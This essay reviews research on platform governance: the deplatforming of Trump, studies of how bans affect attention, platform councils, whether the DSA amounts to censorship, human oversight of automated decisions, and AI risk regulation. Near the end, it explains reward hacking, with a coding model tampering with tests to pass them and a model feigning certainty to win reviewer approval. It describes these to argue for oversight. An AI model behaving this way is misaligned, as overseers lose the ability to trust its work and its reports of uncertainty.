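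For their 2021 study *Can Platforms Cancel Politicians?*, Fertmann and Kettemann put nine questions to more than 30 researchers covering 15 European countries. None reported a statutory duty on social networks to carry official information. Such duties existed only for broadcasters, mostly in emergencies. Most countries also had no specific law on how platforms may restrict politicians or parties. Italy was a possible exception, because its constitution protects the political activity of members of parliament and might shield their posts. Kettemann and Tiedeke describe an earlier case in which a court in Rome made Facebook restore the account of CasaPound, a far-right party.

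Many politicians objected to the bans even though they had little sympathy for Trump. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called them problematic, as did Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin. Merkel's spokesman said that legislators, not company managers, should set the limits of free expression. Officials in France and Hungary spoke of private censorship. In Austria, the Green politician Michel Reimon thought the ban entirely right but was troubled that no court or other legal authority controlled it. Thomas Lohninger, a digital rights campaigner, pointed out that the companies acted only once it was clear that the Democrats would control the next government. The attack on the Capitol happened at almost the same time, however, so the timing proves little.

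Fertmann and Kettemann defend the ban. They argue that Trump had lost an election and was trying to steal it by urging his followers to fight, and that a European candidate who did the same would rightly lose their accounts too. They add that critics overlooked that fundamental rights do not directly bind platforms, and that in many countries an office holder acting officially cannot invoke those rights.

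These points do not answer Merkel's question of who should make such decisions. The ban may have been correct even if a platform should not have made the decision. A statute could at least specify when a platform may suspend a head of government, for how long, and what appeal must be available.

In several countries, a large share of removals affected far-right parties and their members. The editors see no indication of bias, because they say the far right posted more content that justified removal. They may be right, but the study is weak evidence for this because it does not compare similar posts from different parties.

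The bans did not last. The Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension in May 2021 but objected that the company had imposed it indefinitely, a penalty its rules did not contain. Facebook then set a term of two years. Trump sued all three companies in July 2021, and each of them settled after his re-election:

| Service | Suspension | Reinstatement | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, now X | January 2021, permanent | November 2022, under Elon Musk | About $10 million, February 2025 |
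| Facebook and Instagram | January 2021, indefinite, later two years | February 2023 | $25 million, January 2025 |
| YouTube | January 2021, indefinite | March 2023 | $24.5 million, September 2025 |

The companies had little reason to pay under the case law, and a federal judge had already dismissed the claim against Twitter in 2022. They more likely paid because a sitting president can harm their businesses in many other ways. Merkel had worried about the reverse, companies having power over politicians.

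### Do bans reduce attention?

The case for deplatforming depends partly on whether it works. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver, Cluet-i-Martinell and their co-authors (2025) examined 165 bans of 101 people between 2016 and 2021 for their study *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*. They measured attention by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which also capture interest in people who have moved to other platforms. To separate the effect of a ban from general trends, they compared people who had just lost an account with others who would lose one later.

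After twelve months, bans had reduced attention by an estimated 63 percent on Google (95 percent confidence interval: 46 to 75 percent) and 43 percent on Wikipedia (24 to 57 percent). Attention fell more for people who were already well known and for those banned over misinformation. Bans from several platforms reduced attention further.

A ban usually follows a scandal, and the scandal itself affects attention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, using Trump as their example, argue that such events can only increase attention, so the true effect of a ban must be at least as large as their estimate. This is plausible for an activist who becomes notorious overnight. It is less plausible for Trump, who left office two weeks after the attack on the Capitol and would have lost some attention anyway.

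The study also found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and suggests that platforms consider temporary ones. Temporary bans would suit a legal order that demands proportionate penalties. But the Google estimate for this comparison ranges from 46 percent less attention to 135 percent more, so the study could easily have missed a large difference. The results for politicians as a group are about as imprecise.

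A ban that reduces the attention someone gets may not reduce harm. Earlier studies that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review found that people banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab, a network with looser rules. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, another network popular on the far right, its users' overall activity on fringe platforms did not fall. Bans probably work better against people whom most users come across by chance than against those with a devoted following, such as many politicians.

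## Platform councils, human oversight and AI regulation

The dispute over Trump's accounts was partly about who should make such decisions. In June 2021, a few weeks after the Oversight Board's ruling on Trump, *One Council to Rule Them All* (Kettemann and Fertmann 2021) suggested that platform councils could make platforms' rule-making more accountable. In the late 1940s, the radio pioneer Hans Bredow, after whom HBI is named, wanted a similar council to represent the population in broadcasting decisions, and Germany's public broadcasters still have such councils.

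### What platform councils could do

HBI, HIIG and Kettemann's institute in Innsbruck then ran a project on councils, funded by the Mercator Foundation. More than 30 researchers worked in regional groups for Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe. Kettemann and Schulz (2023) published the four regional reports with their own conclusions in *Platform://Democracy*. They concede that there is little evidence on how best to build a council.

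A platform council's members could be experts, elected users or citizens drawn by lot. A broad membership may make decisions look more legitimate, but it also slows them down, and lay members may struggle to assess a recommendation algorithm. People who have worked for a platform know its systems but may not be independent of it. In HIIG's *More Power to the People* (2024), Kettemann also asks whether a council should set the broad lines of moderation through a few precedents or work like a court and review every decision that a user contests.

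The bodies and proposals in the project differ widely on both points:

| Council | Who chooses the members | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, later mainly the Board itself | Binding decisions on single posts, non-binding advice on rules |
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council (dissolved) | Twitter, from civil society organisations | Advice only |
| India's Grievance Appellate Committees | The central government | Binding decisions on users' appeals |
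| Elected council (proposal) | Users, platform workers and outside groups, in secret online votes | Decisions on data use, with regulators' help if the company refuses |
| Commission on platform rules (proposal by Kettemann and Schulz) | Drawn from established research centres and expert networks | Advice on rules, not on single posts |

The Oversight Board is the most developed of these, and its caseload shows why a council cannot easily hear every user's appeal. By early 2023 it had received over two million appeals and taken up 42 cases, roughly one in 48,000, on a budget of more than 100 million dollars. India's committees face the same problem without such a budget. According to the chapter on India, if users appealed only 0.1 percent of the decisions reported by a handful of platforms, the three committees of three members each would receive tens of thousands of appeals a month.

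Critics in the project also find the Board too distant from the places it rules on. Nashilongo Gervasius, a Namibian researcher, examined its African cases and concluded that the Board applied global standards with little attention to national or regional law. Kuda Hove, an independent researcher, therefore proposes voluntary national councils modelled on press regulation.

### Objections to councils

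One worry is that the company or the state will capture a council. In India, for example, an official from a government ministry chairs each of the three committees, which the government created after months of conflict with Twitter over posts about farmers' protests. An elected council would be harder to capture, but fewer than one percent of Facebook's users voted on its terms in 2009, and with turnout that low, a small organised group could probably win most of the seats.

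A platform council's mandate may also be too weak to matter. Riku Neuvonen, a Finnish media lawyer, looked at 32 press and media councils and found that only four can impose sanctions. He still thinks well of some of them, including the Finnish council, which has worked for more than 50 years. But journalists follow its code because they identify with their profession. Content moderators are mostly outsourced workers without a professional code, and much moderation is automated, so a platform council could not rely on the same loyalty.

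Even a council that works well needs funding. Kate Klonick, an American legal scholar, expects companies to cut voluntary councils in an economic downturn. Owners can also dissolve them, as Elon Musk did with Twitter's council soon after he bought the company. Luca Belli, who teaches law in Rio de Janeiro, adds that large platforms can afford a council while new competitors cannot. China avoids this problem by requiring only large platforms to have an independent supervisory board for data protection.

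The most far-reaching objection, made by Belli, is that platforms can use councils to put off real regulation. Clara Iglesias Keller and Theresa Züger, two researchers in Berlin, make a related point using a distinction from political science. A body can be legitimate because the people affected have a say in it, because its procedures are good, or because its results are good. They argue that councils mostly improve procedures, and that a fair appeal changes little if the company still writes the rules.

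Kettemann and Schulz accept most of this, and list ethics-washing, confused responsibility and weaker state regulators among the drawbacks. Their main reply is "regulated self-regulation", in which the state sets a legal framework and the platforms cooperate because they have to comply with it. They also want several kinds of council to operate in parallel and watch one another. The legal framework addresses Klonick's worry about funding if the law requires the council to exist. Parallel councils are a weaker safeguard against capture, since a company can pick the council it likes best when they disagree.

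Their own proposal is a commission modelled on the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. It would advise on rules of special public interest, such as exceptions for public figures, the treatment of media content and the diversity of recommendations. In their view, neither platforms alone nor states should set these rules. The commission would not rule on individual posts, because they consider it almost impossible to represent a whole society in a body that judges single cases.

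This is the most realistic of the designs, since a small expert body can handle a few dozen questions of principle. But the Venice Commission's opinions are influential partly because the EU and the Council of Europe rely on them when they put pressure on governments. A commission for platforms would need someone to use its opinions to put pressure on companies, most plausibly the regulators under the DSA. It would also involve experts choosing other experts, which does little to give users a say in the rules.

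Kettemann and Schulz named a German advisory council as a test case. Germany's statute implementing the DSA set one up, with members from research, civil society and business. The council advises the national regulator, so even great success would be little evidence that a council can influence a company. The idea of turning the Oversight Board into a dispute body under the DSA has gone further, but through a separate organisation, the Appeals Centre Europe. The Board's trust provided its start-up money, and Ireland certified it in 2024.

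### Is the DSA censorship?

Critics on the American and European right say the state already has too much influence over what platforms delete. US Vice President J.D. Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In July 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report describing the DSA as a foreign censorship threat. That December, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for transparency failures, and Musk called for abolishing the EU.

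In a study for KommAustria, the Austrian regulator, Kettemann and two co-authors examined the charge that the Digital Services Act (DSA) amounts to censorship. Leibniz-HBI's *The Protection of Freedom of Expression in the Digital Services Act* (2025) presents the main findings. Kettemann and his co-authors argue that the DSA distinguishes illegal content from merely harmful content and requires quick removal only of the former. They admit that the duty to report on risks from lawful content may lead platforms to restrict legitimate speech, but they regard this as an unintended side effect, not censorship. On balance, they think the law improves the protection of expression. KommAustria supervises platforms under the DSA, so it had an interest in this result, though they also tell regulators to prevent moderation from gradually eroding free speech.

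After a newspaper article on the same subject in March 2026, Kettemann and Schulz gave a longer answer in HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026). They rely largely on the definition in German constitutional law, where censorship means state control of publications before they appear. The DSA provides for no such control. Many critics use the word more loosely, for state pressure that leads a company to delete lawful posts. Kettemann and Schulz seem to use it similarly when they accuse the critics of double standards, citing Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US broadcasting regulator, who threatened to review broadcasters' licences over a late-night comedian. If such informal pressure counts as censorship, one cannot dismiss the complaint about the DSA by definition alone.

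The better reply is that the pressure has a different purpose. Carr wanted a particular person off the air, whereas the DSA sets general duties and lets users challenge what a platform does with their posts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that appeals under the DSA had restored millions of posts and other items (Virkkunen, 2026). That is a benefit, but it also means that platforms had wrongly removed millions of items, and users who never appealed presumably lost many more.

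Kettemann and Schulz blame this over-deletion partly on lopsided penalties, a problem already familiar from the NetzDG. They want national regulators to tell platforms that careless deletion can itself be a systemic risk under the DSA. They also worry that companies, auditors and authorities may turn political conflicts into compliance exercises and decide among themselves which risks are acceptable. At one point, though, they list disinformation among the things that limit freedom of expression. No general German law forbids false statements, and critics of the DSA fear that the line between false and illegal statements will become blurred.

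"Trusted flaggers" are also disputed. These are organisations that a national regulator certifies and whose reports of illegal content platforms must treat as a priority. Lindner (2024), in *Trusted Flagger als Gefahr für die Meinungsfreiheit*, sees unacceptable dangers for free expression in how the DSA works in practice. Kettemann and Schulz answer that flaggers only report content, while the platform decides what to do with it. This is correct in law, but a moderator with little time may well trust a certified organisation. It therefore matters that the KommAustria study would admit only organisations with a record of accurate and restrained reporting.

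### People in automated decisions

Software applies most platform rules, no matter who sets them. Article 20 of the DSA therefore requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on user complaints and prohibits platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. The law does not specify how long a person must look at a case, or whether they need the authority to overrule the software.

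HIIG's project Human in the Loop? studies what makes human oversight of automated decisions useful. In lending, a bank's statistical model uses income, employment and repayment history to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. A credit officer checks the result and may see, for instance, that a self-employed applicant has a short credit history but a sound business. The model applies the same criteria to everyone, and the officer adds knowledge of the context. Züger, Kettemann, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied what influences the human role in consumer lending in *Crediting Humans*.

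In *Forget the “killing machine”* (HIIG, 2026), Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn, HIIG's head of science communication, report a key finding of the project, that many people, from developers and managers to case workers and users, already take part in every automated decision. They write that adding more people does not help, and that an organisation has to put the right people in the right places, tell them what the system cannot do, and make clear who is responsible. In support, they cite the lending study and a 2025 code of conduct on human-machine decisions in content moderation, which Kettemann wrote with Katharina Mosene and others.

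They describe the credit model's output as a basis for a decision, not the decision itself. The EU's Court of Justice was more sceptical in a 2023 case about Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency. It held that calculating a score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank employee who almost always follows the score is only nominally involved in the decision. This fits the project's finding better than the project's own example.

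Kettemann and Efferenn also want "humble" systems that stop and refer the decision to a person when the data are thin or the case is complex. If a platform reviewed a million posts a day and its software referred five percent of them to people, checking these 50,000 posts at five minutes each would occupy more than 500 people for a full working day. At 30 seconds each, the pace at one of Facebook's contractors, about 50 people could do it, but they would hardly have time to think about context. A company can also make the software less humble by having it refer fewer cases.

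### The argument against the "killing machine"

The main target of the article by Kettemann and Efferenn is a cover story that *Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine, published at the end of February 2026. The magazine compared the rise of AI with the invention of the atomic bomb and called AI a potential "killing machine". The article answers it in these steps:

1. *Der Spiegel* lumps together very different systems, among them language models that hackers misuse, drones in Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots.
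2. The fear of extinction requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people at any intellectual task. No such system exists, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will. The magazine quotes Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and at 10 to 20 percent, but science has no way to check these figures.
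3. Machines have no intentions or interests. People build and deploy them, and whatever goals they serve are human ones.
4. The danger therefore lies in poorly designed institutions, and the task is to design better ones. The talk of killing machines distracts from harms that already exist, such as biased training data and decisions that nobody can explain.

The first step is right and useful. Drones and chatbots need very different rules, and a law against "AI" in general would probably regulate neither well.

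The second step is weaker, because the absence of AGI today is no reason to ignore it in laws meant to last for decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50 percent. Legg helps run a company that is trying to build AGI, and his figure is no easier to check than Amodei's. But if the probability is unknown, nobody can assume it is close to zero. The EU took almost two years to adopt the DSA after the Commission proposed it, and more than another year to apply it in full. On Legg's estimate, a legislator who waits for AGI to exist would start too late.

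The claim that machines have no intentions is harder to assess, because it depends partly on what "intention" means. Reward hacking, as engineers call it, is more concrete. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, the model can learn to raise the score without doing the task. For example, a coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program.

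This can happen without any developer wanting it. Much of it is harmless, and developers try to catch it before they release a model. But training can evidently produce a tendency that conflicts with what users and developers want. Such a tendency needs to be guarded against, even if one refuses to call it an intention.

Kettemann and Efferenn could reply that people chose the grader and ran the training, so responsibility remains human. That is true, but the machine can still be dangerous in its own right. German law has long handled a similar combination. Someone who keeps a dog as a pet is liable when it bites, even if they did nothing wrong, because animals act unpredictably. The article's conclusion that people must design responsible institutions still holds, but it does not follow that the danger lies mainly in the institutions. Engineers also have to find out what the system has learned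 to do.

Reward hacking also matters for the human in the loop. A humble system has to report its uncertainty accurately, but a model rewarded for a reviewer's approval may learn to appear certain when the reviewer prefers quick answers. The reviewer then needs an independent check, such as a sample of cases that other people decide without seeing the model's answer.

### From weapons to chatbots

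Kettemann and Efferenn criticise *Der Spiegel* for ignoring the diplomacy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and 156 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on them in December 2025. The article overstates the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest.

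The talks under the convention are slow. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. A group of government experts first met in 2017 and has yet to produce a binding rule. Kettemann and Efferenn are right that diplomats are working on the problem, but after so many years the talks are weak evidence that institutions can solve it.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, excludes military uses. For civilian uses it requires much of what Kettemann and Efferenn ask for, although they do not mention the Act. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. A bank that uses such a system must assign its oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but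 in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

European law has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice that helps them comply counts people losing control of a model among these risks. The law thus already makes companies responsible for dangerous machine behaviour, without requiring anyone to settle first whether machines have intentions.

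On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot in the top tier of the DSA. Pfitzer (2026) explains the reasoning in *ChatGPT wird VLOSE*. ChatGPT has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU by OpenAI's own count, and the Commission sees it as a hybrid service that both answers prompts and searches the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the tier's additional duties. It is not yet clear how the Commission will treat other chatbots.

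The designation only partly fits a chatbot. Much of the DSA's protection for users concerns posts that a platform has deleted, and its rules on complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, not to search engines. Someone who gets a slanted answer about an election from ChatGPT has had no post deleted and has no decision to appeal. The EU relies on the company's own risk assessment and the Commission's supervision in such cases.
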